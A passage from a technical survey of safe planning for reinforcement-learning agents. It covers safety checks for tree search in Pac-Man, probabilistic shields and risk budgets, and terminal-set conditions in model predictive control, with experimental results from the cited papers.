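Alternatively, the planner could fall back to the longest guarantee available. It would find the largest *h* that each action passes and keep only the actions for which this *h* is highest. In the corridor, the largest *h* is 9 for going right and 0 for going left. An action that fails at one safety horizon fails at every longer one, so the solver can try *h* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the check fails or time runs out. *Positional Games and QBF* recommends this order, called iterative deepening, for solving games. The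 early checks add little time because the last one takes much longer.

This rule compares states by their rank, which *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2012) defines as the number of turns in which a player can force a win. Falling back to the longest guarantee means choosing the action that leads to the state with the highest rank for the ghosts. Ghosts that played perfectly would still win, and the rank would fall by one each turn. Ghosts that move at random seldom carry out a perfect attack, so every extra step gives Pac-Man another chance to escape.

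This fallback ignores probabilities. Suppose one action leads to a certain collision in five steps, and another has a one-in-a-million risk of a collision in three. The first is guaranteed safe for four steps and the second for only two, so the rule selects the first, despite its certain collision. Comparing the probabilities of staying safe would avoid this mistake.

### The Pac-Man experiment

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested the three-step guarantee and the safe rollouts separately and together. For each move, the search ran 100 iterations and drew 100 rollouts from every new point in the tree. They ran 100 games per method in each setting and counted a game as a draw if it was unfinished after 300 steps. People also played on the small grid and could slow the game down as much as they liked. The paper does not report how many people took part or how experienced they were.

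| Grid and ghosts | Method | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Draws (%) | Pills eaten (of 25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4 random | Plain search | 17 | 59 | 24 | 16.7 | −215 |
| | 3-step guarantee | 25 | 54 | 21 | 17.8 | −146 |
| | Safe rollouts | 71 | 29 | 0 | 22.1 | 292 |
| | Both | 85 | 15 | 0 | 23.4 | 469 |
| | People | 44 | 56 | 0 | 18.9 | 58 |
| Small, 1 pursuing and 3 random | Plain search | 11 | 85 | 4 | 14.9 | −340 |
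| | 3-step guarantee | 16 | 82 | 2 | 15.3 | −291 |
| | Safe rollouts | 27 | 70 | 3 | 17.1 | −147 |
| | Both | 33 | 66 | 1 | 17.8 | −92 |
| | People | 24 | 76 | 0 | 15.1 | −166 |
| Large, 4 random | Plain search | 1 | 10 | 89 | 14.9 | −183 |
| | Both | 95 | 5 | 0 | 24.1 | 517 |

Most of the improvement came from the safe rollouts. Against random ghosts, they raised the win rate by 54 percentage points on their own, while the guarantee raised it by 8, from 17 to 25 wins in 100 games. The guarantee's increase could be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur in about one comparison in six if the guarantee had no effect.

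The four comparisons on the small grid together give better evidence for the guarantee. Adding it to the safe rollouts increased the wins from 71 to 85, a difference that would occur by chance about once in sixty comparisons. With a pursuing ghost, the gains were 5 and 6 points, each within the range expected by chance. But all four differences favored the guarantee and averaged 8 points, which would happen about once in 250 times if the guarantee had no effect. It probably helped, though much less than the rollouts did.

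The guarantee had little effect partly because it was often unavailable when Pac-Man needed it. An action that passes the three-step check cannot lead to contact on the next step, so in every game that Pac-Man lost under the guarantee, no action can have passed the check on his last move. Against random ghosts, this happened in 54 of the 100 games with the guarantee alone and in 15 with both methods. With a pursuer, it happened in 82 games with the guarantee alone and in 66 with both methods. The paper does not report how often the check failed earlier in a game or in games that Pac-Man survived.

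On the large grid, the main benefit was speed. Plain search lost only 10 games but ran out of time in 89, with an average of 15 pills eaten. With both methods together, Pac-Man lost 5 games and won the rest. The safe rollouts probably made the value of food easier to detect. When many random continuations end in a 500-point loss, one 10-point pill hardly shows in the average.

Plain search took about 200 seconds per move on a computing cluster, and the version with both methods took about three times as long. Given that much time, plain search could build a tree roughly three times as large, but its win rate against random ghosts on the small grid rose only to 26%. With fewer iterations and rollouts, the version with both methods needed 5 seconds per move on an ordinary laptop and still won 76% of its games. The program was a prototype written in Python, so a better implementation could be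 much faster.

The experiment cannot show how either horizon affects the results, because *H* was always 10 and *h* was always 3. A two-step guarantee might have worked just as well, and a five-step one might have prevented more losses or, with the same fallback, left Pac-Man unprotected more often.

### The follow-up studies

In their 2023 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the three-step guarantee with a rule covering the next eight steps. It treats the ghosts as random rather than hostile, and allows only the actions with the highest probability of keeping Pac-Man safe for those eight steps. At least one such action always exists, so the system never has to stop pruning. But the calculation was too slow to repeat throughout the tree, so they applied the rule only to the move Pac-Man was about to make. Chakraborty's thesis gives the fullest results, again for 100 games per method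 on the small grid with four random ghosts.

| Method | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Random moves, 8-step rule | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| Plain search | 8 | 87 | 5 |
| Search, 8-step rule | 36 | 25 | 39 |
| Search, safe rollouts | 55 | 44 | 1 |
| Search, both | 90 | 9 | 1 |

The eight-step rule had a large effect even without search. When Pac-Man chose randomly among the moves the rule allowed, he survived in 70% of the games, although he seldom ate all the food. Adding the rule to the search increased the win rate by 28 percentage points without safe rollouts and 35 with them, compared with 8 and 14 for the three-step guarantee.

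The longer safety horizon may not be the reason for the improvement, because several other things changed at the same time. The new rule compares probabilities instead of requiring certainty, applies only at the root of the tree, and always leaves a restricted set of actions. The search was also much smaller, with 40 iterations and 20 rollouts per new point, so plain search started from a lower win rate. In the thesis, safe rollouts were also produced by simulating random games and discarding those with a collision. This was much faster than using the SAT-based tool and led to a similar win rate.

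Neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis varied *H* or *h* in Pac-Man. The planning horizon stayed at 10, and every version of the new rule looked eight steps ahead. (By contrast, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* did vary the safety horizon of its shield, in other environments.)

The follow-up work focused on the time per move. The search with safe rollouts took 9 seconds, and the eight-step rule added about 8 more. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the rule, which reduced those 8 seconds to 3 milliseconds. The win rate fell from 90% to 71% when they used the network only at the root. But the network was fast enough to use at every node in the search tree, which raised the win rate to 87% at 9.8 seconds per move.

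Training the network took about 9,000 hours of processor time, which it is estimated to save over about 4 million uses of the rule, or 40,000 games. The network can also be wrong about a position. When Pac-Man took the action the network rated safest, he survived 58% of games, compared with 70% under the exact rule. With a network trained on the same amount of data from randomly generated positions, he survived only 18%. The first network was trained on positions that came up in play and that earlier versions of it had got wrong.

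## Limits on the probability of harm within a few steps

When no action passes a worst-case check, a planner can still use a limit on the probability of harm to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-two risk, if it has a model of how the other agents move. But small risks add up when the planner takes them repeatedly, and a limit that covers only the next few steps does not by itself limit the total risk.

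### The probabilistic shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, rate each action by the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after taking it. Let *r*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the probability of harm within *h* steps if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as safely as possible. For ghosts with a known policy μ, it follows from the survival probability *S*<sub>n</sub>:

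*r*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) = 1 − Σ<sub>b</sub> μ(*b* | *s*, *a*) · *S*<sub>h−1</sub>(*s*′)

The shield allows the action if

δ · *r*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) ≤ min<sub>a′</sub> *r*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*′)

The shield's threshold δ ranges from 0, which allows every action, to 1, which allows only the safest actions. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk. In the three-cell corridor with a wandering ghost on the left and a pursuing one on the right, the risk is 0.33 for going left and 0.93 for going right, so a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks the move right.

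The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has a move. But it limits the risk of other actions only relative to the risk of the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, however small, unless δ is 0.

The rating also assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to harm with high probability. They mention a stricter alternative that assumes the worst later choices and sets an absolute limit, but it might block every action.

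Their shield looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man. Over unlimited time, the probability of harm is often 1 whatever the agent does, and the shield would then allow every action. A finite horizon also makes the model smaller, because distant ghosts can be left out, and limits how much errors accumulate in the model of the ghosts' behaviour, which the researchers had learned from observation. By their count, the classic maze has about 10<sup>50</sup> states with the food pills and 10<sup>12</sup> without. They divided the smaller model into pieces of about a million states each. For the largest maze, computing the shield took almost 270,000 calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.

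Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this preparation by analysing only the states the agent may soon reach, while it is moving towards its next decision. They tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake. They warn that with a finite horizon, the agent may reach a state where every action is dangerous, and recommend a horizon longer than the distance between two decisions.

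### One ghost at a time

Jansen and colleagues reduced the computation further by considering each ghost separately. In a maze of 100 cells, Pac-Man and four ghosts have 10<sup>10</sup> combinations of positions, while Pac-Man and one ghost have 10<sup>4</sup>. The shield then combines the risks as if they were independent. For two ghosts with risks *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the combined risk is *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, so risks of 10% and 20% give 28%.

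This can greatly underestimate the danger, because each calculation lets Pac-Man choose the best escape from one ghost alone. Suppose he is in the middle of a corridor 13 cells long, and a ghost at each end is certain to enter and chase him. He could escape either ghost alone by running out of the opposite end, so both separate risks are 0. The combined figure is therefore also 0, even though the two ghosts are certain to catch him on the seventh step.

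The shield was tested on a simple learning agent during its first 300 games of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but Pac-Man rarely won against three ghosts and never against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep him from being surrounded. The separate calculations probably contributed, since they don't account for this danger. The mazes also grew with the number of ghosts, so the results cannot show how much each factor mattered.

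### How small risks add up

An agent that takes a 0.001 risk of harm at every step comes to harm within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Limiting the probability of harm within *h* steps seems to give a stronger guarantee than limiting it at each step.

1. Divide a run of *N* steps into *m* successive windows of *h* steps each, so that *m* = *N*/*h*.
2. Suppose that whenever the agent begins a window unharmed, its probability of harm within that window is at most *p*.
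3. The first harm has to fall in one of the windows. For any particular window, the probability of this is at most *p*.
4. The total risk is therefore at most *mp*. Multiplying the chances of surviving each window gives the slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.001 and ten-step windows, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 9.5%.

The second step of the argument relies on the unstated premise that a low-risk continuation exists wherever the agent is when a window begins. This premise is false in the blind alley. Suppose the exit is blocked with probability 0.3 and the limit on risk is 1% over three steps. An agent that enters the alley faces no risk in its first two windows. When the third begins, it is six steps in, and its only action has a risk of 30%. According to the argument, the risk over all nine steps would be at most 3%.

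Replanning causes another problem, even where a safe continuation always exists. Suppose that at every step an agent can choose between a shortcut, with an immediate risk of 0.1%, and a detour with none. A shield that limits the ten-step risk to 0.1% allows the shortcut, because it calculates the risk as if the agent will take detours for the other nine steps. It repeats this calculation at the next step and allows the shortcut again. An agent that always takes the shortcut has a ten-step risk of about 1% and a 1,000-step risk of 63%. The general bound for an agent that replans at every step is therefore *Np* rather than *Np*/*h*. The longer check can still reveal dangers earlier than a one-step check, but it gives no better bound on total risk.

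Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, calculate a limit on each step that is strict enough to protect a whole mission. A system stays safe throughout *N* steps with probability at least *S* if its probability of being safe at each step is at least 1 − (1 − *S*)/*N*. For 99% over 1,000 steps, this is 99.999% at each step. Such a limit can be far too cautious, because it comes from adding up the probabilities of violation at every step, and violations tend to cluster. If a car strays into a forbidden area and stays there for 100 steps, the same accident is counted 100 times.

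The term "joint chance constraint" can leave unclear which period a limit covers. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out that engineers use it for limits over a single step, the whole mission, or a prediction horizon that is usually shorter than the mission.

### Carrying the risk forward

An agent can control its total risk by tracking it from one plan to the next. Suppose a mission must succeed with probability 90%, and the original plan has exactly that probability of success. Halfway through, the agent is equally likely to be in a good position, from which it will certainly succeed, or a bad one, from which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the planner applies the 90% requirement again, it has no acceptable plan in the bad position. In the good position, it may switch to a riskier plan that succeeds only 90% of the time, which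 lowers the overall probability of success to 85%.

Wang and Gros instead compare each new plan with the old one. From the agent's current state, the new plan's probability of success must be at least γ<sub>k</sub> times that of the old plan, where γ<sub>k</sub> is a chosen factor of at most 1. The old plan always meets this condition, so the planner always has a plan it can use. They proved that the mission's probability of success is then at least the first plan's guaranteed probability multiplied by all the factors. For example, if the first plan guarantees 95% and the mission requires 90%, each of 99 new plans can use a factor of about 0.9995. Each plan in their method extends to the end of the mission, and they left shorter receding horizons to later work.

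If an agent's mission has no fixed end, the risk allowed at each step must shrink over time to keep the total risk within a limit. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, spread a total risk ε over infinitely many steps by allowing 6ε/(π²(*t* + 1)²) at step *t*, starting from *t* = 0. With ε = 1%, the allowance is 0.61% at the first step and 0.006% at the tenth. The shield permits the agent's chosen action if the long-run risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is below the current allowance. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

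Their theorem limits the probability of ever coming to harm to ε, provided that the backup policy's initial risk is below ε. This condition is slightly too weak. Suppose ε is 10% and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%. The allowance at the second step is 1.52%, so the agent may take an optional risk of 1.5%, for a total of 10.4%. The guarantee holds if the backup policy's initial risk and all the allowances add up to no more than ε.

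Goodall and Belardinelli check long-run risk with a finite calculation by assuming that if an action's long-run risk exceeds the allowance, its risk within a detection horizon of *H*\* steps does too. *H*\* is rarely known in advance, so they suggest increasing it until the agent is as safe as required.

Fixed allowances waste any risk the agent does not use, so the recommended practice is to update the remaining budget, subtracting only the risk of harm at the present step. Suppose the budget is 5% and the agent takes an action with a total risk of 3%, of which 1% is immediate. Subtracting all 3% would count the other 2% twice, once now and again later. Subtracting only the immediate 1% and adjusting for the agent's survival leaves (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or 4.04%.

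Another approach is to make the remaining budget part of the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this when the designer knows how the system moves, and proves that the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. *ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to agents without a model and requires the budgets to approximately satisfy two conditions: after each step they average out to the previous budget, and some policy can stay within each of them.

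Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with the 2025 shield on four small problems with known transition probabilities. Both met the safety limits to within statistical error, and the new method earned more reward on all four. In a small Pac-Man game with a required safety of 99%, the new method was safe in 99.7% of games with an average reward of 0.995, while the 2025 shield was safe in 99.3% with an average reward of 0.966. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the 2025 shield's larger set of choices, since its agent must also choose how to divide the budget among the possible next states.

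### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the shield of Jansen and colleagues can let the total risk exceed a limit even though each action it allows looks acceptable. In their example, an agent passes three points. At each of the first two it can take a shortcut, which causes harm with probability 0.1, or a safe detour. At the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. The total risk must not exceed 0.2.

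At the first point, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, and taking the shortcut raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this, and it allows the shortcut at the second point too because the figures are the same. An agent that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent took the detour at the first point, but this shield does not take earlier choices into account.

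A shield with memory solves this example, but Heck and colleagues proved that memory cannot solve the general problem. An ideal shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that already stays within it. If the limit is zero, a shield can do both by blocking every action that adds any risk. But for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states in which no shield can do both.

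For a limit of 0.5, the proof uses a fork where the environment moves the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. In each room, the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one.

1. A policy that chooses the fatal action in A and the harmless one in B has a risk of 0.5. It is within the limit, so the ideal shield must allow the fatal action in A.
2. A policy that chooses the harmless action in A and the fatal one in B also has a risk of 0.5, so the shield must allow the fatal action in B.
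3. The shield then also allows a policy that chooses the fatal action in both rooms, and that policy is certain to cause harm.

The shield has information only about the room the agent has entered. To enforce a limit on the probability of harm, it would also need information about what the agent would have done in the other room.

### Accounting for what might have happened

Any practical shield therefore has to assume something about the branches it does not observe. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those branches. At each step, it subtracts the lowest available risk from the risk of the chosen action and multiplies the difference by the probability of having reached that point. It blocks an action that would bring the sum of these products above the limit minus the lowest risk achievable at the start.

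In the three-point example, this budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09, and the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks the second for exceeding the budget. At the fork, the budget is 0.5, and the fatal action in either room uses exactly 0.5. The shield allows the action in both rooms, so it never blocks a safe policy but cannot guarantee the limit.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the other branches, and allows a risk only after the agent has acted safely enough to offset it. In the three-point example, an agent that takes the first detour is then allowed to take the second shortcut. At the fork, the shield blocks the fatal action in both rooms. It guarantees that the probability of harm stays within the limit, but it also blocks many safe policies.

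A *saturated* shield guarantees that the limit holds and could not permit any further policy without losing that guarantee. At the fork, it might allow the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 in A and up to 0.7 in B. The total risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Many other ways of dividing the risk between A and B work equally well, and the designer has to choose one in advance.

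Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what agents tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices in order. They add a choice if even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the limit. The order matters because an early choice can use up allowed risk that a more useful later one would need.

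An online version learns while the agent is operating but updates only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would allow the fatal action in whichever of A or B the run led to, and the total risk would again be 1.

They tested the shields on four problems, each with three agents and three limits, for 36 combinations. They compared these shields with a classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, and with an additive version of Jansen and colleagues' shield that limits the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The original ratio version behaved like the classical shield because every problem had a way to avoid harm completely. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward, and its last column covers the shield built from records.

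| Problem | Limit | Classical: risk / actions allowed | Additive: risk / actions allowed | Built from records: risk / actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 5% / 85% |
| Drone delivery, small | 20% | 0% / 21% | 24% / 100% | 20% / 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 20% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20% / 74% |

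The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The shields built from records never exceeded it and usually allowed more actions than the other safe shields. In the large delivery problem, the additive shield happened to stay within the limit while allowing more actions. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive one.

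In most cases, about 40,000 recorded choices were enough to come close to the most permissive result. The online shield could check at least 700 actions per second. These guarantees have no time limit, but they require knowing the exact transition probabilities and the lowest long-run risk from every state. The largest problem had about 87,000 states, far fewer than even a small Pac-Man grid has.

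### Limiting risk inside the search tree

Tree search needs only a simulator, so it can handle larger problems. Some recent planners change its objective to make it more cautious. The search of Trinh and colleagues ranks actions by their worst outcomes at every level of the tree. Its error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of simulations. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* minimises (1/β) ln E[exp(β*Z*)], where *Z* is the total cost over *H* steps and a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. With β = 5, a 1% chance of a cost of 1 counts as much as a certain cost of 0.18. The search converges to the best value of this measure, but more slowly for larger β. Both methods cover only the *H* steps of the plan, and neither sets a limit on the probability of harm.

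Zhang and colleagues limit the average total cost of the worst outcomes over *H* steps. One of their two algorithms also adds a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a state more often. They proved that this algorithm meets the limit with probability at least 1 − 2/*T*² − 2exp(−2ε<sub>0</sub>²), where *T* is the number of points added to the tree and ε<sub>0</sub> sets the size of the margin. With ε<sub>0</sub> = 1, the guaranteed probability is never more than 73%, however long the search runs.

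In simulated motorway driving with *H* = 20, this algorithm had an average cost of 0.15, compared with 0.57 for standard MCTS, and earned about twice the reward. It did similarly well at junctions, on roundabouts and on a racetrack. But these results are little evidence that it limits collisions, because the limit on total cost was 0.2*H*, or 4, and a crash added only 1. A plan that was certain to end in one crash could therefore satisfy the limit. The paper reports average costs but not how often the cars crashed.

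*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) extends the limit to the whole run. Its planner limits the expected total cost over all remaining steps, and the number of remaining steps falls by one after each move. If harm has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost equals the probability of harm.

At each point in the tree, the planner estimates the highest reward available for every level of expected cost. It can then randomise between two actions to use its budget exactly. If the budget is 0.05 and the choice is between a safe route with an expected cost of 0 and a risky route with an expected cost of 0.2, the planner takes the risky route a quarter of the time. The budget then becomes 0.2 if it takes the risky route and 0 if it takes the safe one. After the move, the planner gives each possible next state its own budget, so that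 the average still matches the budget for the chosen route.

Two earlier planners made mistakes in this step. RAMCP could let the expected budget grow, in some cases until it ignored the limit altogether. CC-POMCP could set a budget that no policy could meet.

Kurečka and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations per move, their planner exceeds the limit by no more than any chosen tolerance, but the theorem does not give the number of simulations needed. They tested the planner on grids containing gold and fatal traps, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. On the large grids, with runs of 200 steps, it met 80–100% of the non-zero limits, while RAMCP met at most half.

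In a model of Manhattan traffic, where late deliveries incurred a cost, the planner's average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the test settings and exceeded it by at most 0.05 in the rest. CC-POMCP met the limits more often, but by refusing almost every delivery, and it earned as little as a tenth of the reward.

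## How a short horizon can be made safe for all time

A planner with a short horizon can keep an agent safe indefinitely if every plan ends in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever. Control engineers call this requirement a terminal condition. It means the planner does not have to look far enough ahead to see every danger, but it requires working out which end states qualify. Methods differ mainly in whether they do this before deployment, do it at every step, or avoid most of it by being cautious.

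### Why safety carries over

The safe end states form the terminal set. Each must be harmless and have an action, called the backup step, that leads back into the set. A plan of *H* steps is valid if it avoids harm throughout and ends in the terminal set. If nothing in the world is random, one valid plan is enough to keep the agent safe for ever.

1. Suppose the agent has a valid plan and carries out its first action.
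2. The other *H* − 1 actions still lead to the terminal set without harm.
3. Adding one backup step at the end gives a plan of *H* steps that again ends in the terminal set, so it is valid.
4. The agent therefore has a valid plan at the next step too, and by the same argument at every later step. Since every action it takes is the first step of a valid plan, it never comes to harm.

Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The planner usually finds a better plan than the old one, but the agent can still use the old plan if the search runs out of time. The three-step guarantee in Pac-Man had no such fallback, so it could hold at one step and be impossible to renew at the next.

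The proof works for any *H*, even a single step, provided the agent starts with a valid plan. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for planners that carry out several actions before replanning. The new plan then needs one backup step for each action the agent took before replanning.

### What the proof needs when other agents are random

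When other agents move unpredictably, the plan needs a response to each of their possible moves, and every branch must end in the terminal set. From each state in that set, the agent must have an action that leads back into the set whatever the others do. After the others move, the agent keeps the branch that matches their moves and adds a backup step at each of its ends. A planner that considers only fixed sequences can fail to extend its plan this way, because different ends may need different backup steps.

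These conditions may be impossible to meet. If several ghosts can trap Pac-Man wherever he starts, the terminal set is empty and no plan is valid. In traffic, a stopped car is in a terminal state only if other drivers will not run into it.

The proof also requires a limit on how large a disturbance can be in one step. Engineers often model disturbances such as wind as Gaussian noise, which has no such limit. If every state carries some minimum risk per step, however small, harm is certain in the long run, and no terminal set can prevent it. The designer can still limit the probability of harm over a stated period, or ensure at each step that the agent can probably return to safety.

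### The blind alley with a terminal condition

In the blind alley, the junction alone can serve as the terminal set, because the agent can circle the loop there forever. With *H* = 1, a plan that enters the alley ends one step inside it, so the planner rejects it and the agent circles the loop instead. The worst-case check needed seven steps to give the same protection. A longer planning horizon does not weaken the condition, because a plan that stops inside the alley ends outside the terminal set, and a plan that goes through the exit may meet the ghost.

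Now suppose the exit is never blocked (*q* = 0), but the designer still requires every plan to end at the junction. A trip through the alley takes seven steps and earns 12 points, or about 1.7 per step. With *H* = 6, no plan has room for a whole trip, so the agent stays in the loop and earns 1 point per step. With *H* = 7, it enters. (From *H* = 8 to 13, entering now and entering after one circuit earn the same total, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the loop puts off the trip for ever. Even slight discounting makes it enter at once.)

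With a terminal condition, a longer horizon improves performance but does not add safety. The designer can also improve performance without lengthening the horizon, by finding a larger terminal set or a better way to return to it.

### Checking a backup policy by simulation

A small terminal set restricts the agent less if a backup policy can return to it from far away. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses this idea to protect a robot with a learned policy. Before each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's next action, followed by up to *N* steps of the backup policy. If the backup policy reaches the terminal set without harm, the state after the learned action is "recoverable" and the robot may take that action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The proof is the same as before, with a plan that consists of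 one learned action and a series of backup steps. (*MAMPS*, the shield for groups of robots, applies the same method with braking as the backup.)

The check takes little computation because it follows one policy instead of comparing all possible actions. If nothing is random, there is only one path to simulate, so checking 100 steps ahead takes 100 simulated steps. In the harmless alley, six simulated backup steps are enough to show that an agent one step inside can get back to the junction. An agent that plans only one step ahead could therefore enter the alley and earn 1.7 points per step there.

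The disadvantage is extra caution, because a state counts as unrecoverable if this particular backup policy fails, even if another policy would succeed. Random agents also restore much of the computation that fixing the policy avoids. Pac-Man's own choices are no longer in the tree, but four ghosts can still make up to 81 joint moves at each step.

Bastani tested the shield on a cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The backup policy brought the pole upright and then held it there, and *N* was 100. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length it was safe without the shield, and adding the shield only reduced the distance travelled. On runs of 1,000 steps, the pole was outside its permitted range almost all the time without the shield and never with it. With a backup policy that could only hold the pole upright, the cart was just as safe but hardly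 moved, because it never left the terminal set. Bastani calculated that set from an approximation of the cart's motion, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover the experiment.

### Planning a better recovery

A backup policy that simply stops the agent can keep it from ever reaching its goal. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the stop with a short plan. When the learned action fails the check, tree search looks for the most rewarding *n*-step plan that passes only through recoverable states, using a learned estimate of the value of everything after step *n*. If the search finds no such plan, the original backup policy acts.

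Safety depends only on the backup simulation that checks whether states are recoverable, so the planning horizon *n* affects only reward, as in the blind alley. Banerjee and colleagues proved that the reward lost through recovery actions shrinks in proportion to γ<sup>*n*</sup>, given enough search and some conditions on the problem.

They compared the method with Bastani's on 13 simulated tasks, using *n* = 5. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened about 21 times per run on average, compared with 90 for the old one. One of the two largest gains in reward among these eight came in a task where the goal lay inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. For an agent that could accelerate in any direction, the average return in this task rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The old shield kept pushing this agent back from the first opening, so the learned policy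 got little practice at going through. In some easier tasks the methods performed equally well, and in one the old shield gave a slightly higher reward.

Each planned recovery step took about 0.4 seconds in unoptimised code. That is slow for a moving robot, although the agent needs the planner less often as its policy improves. The method also requires an exact model without randomness. The obstacles in these tasks moved, but the shield could predict their positions.

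### Computing the terminal set in advance

Reachability analysis moves the work to before deployment. Let *l*(*s*) be the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the obstacle. The safety value of a state is the largest minimum distance that the robot can maintain from then on:

*V*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>policies</sub> min<sub>t ≥ 0</sub> *l*(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

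The value is 3 centimetres if the best possible policy clears the obstacle by 3 centimetres, and negative if every policy ends in a collision. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest possible terminal set, because from any other state the robot is bound to collide. Using this set removes the caution that comes from relying on one backup policy. When *q* = 0, for example, the set includes the whole alley, so even a one-step planner enters the alley.

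Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, tested this condition on a simulated car driving around fixed obstacles. They computed the safety value in advance at 3.75 million combinations of position, heading and speed. The car planned in steps of 0.01 seconds.

| Planning horizon | Safe runs with the terminal condition | Safe runs without it |
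|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100% | 80% |
| 20 steps | 100% | 90% |
| 40 steps | 99% | 98% |

With the terminal condition, horizon length had almost no effect on safety but a large effect on performance. Compared with the 20-step planner, the 10-step planner did worse on 94% of runs and the 40-step planner on only 10%. The condition slightly reduced performance. At 20 steps, the planner with the condition did better than the one without it on 46% of runs.

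Grids become too large for systems with about six or more dimensions. For a 12-dimensional robot arm, Wang, Jordana and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the safety value. The arm completed 11 of 15 runs safely with the terminal condition and 3 without it. An approximate value gives no formal guarantee, because the network may classify a state as safe even though the arm cannot avoid a collision from there.

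In 2026, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested the approach on an arm with 14 dimensions carrying a heavy load around an obstacle. They ran each method from 100 starting positions. The planning times are averages per step, and each step of the plan covered 40 milliseconds.

| Planning horizon | Safe runs: with condition | Safe runs: without | Planning time: with condition | Planning time: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
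| 6 steps | 80% | 53% | 34 ms | 10 ms |
| 8 steps | 81% | 70% | 29 ms | 13 ms |
| 10 steps | 84% | 81% | 30 ms | 16 ms |
| 15 steps | 88% | 84% | 35 ms | 23 ms |

In the simulation, the terminal condition made the planner much safer at six steps. From ten steps on, the differences in safety were small enough to be due to chance. A 15-step planner without the condition was as safe as a ten-step planner with it, and took less time to compute, because evaluating the network took longer than planning five extra steps. The evidence for the condition was stronger on the real arm, though there were only ten runs per method. With 12-step plans around a virtual obstacle, the arm was safe in eight runs with the condition and three without it. With a filter that used the same safety value to correct the planner's actions afterwards, it was safe in four.

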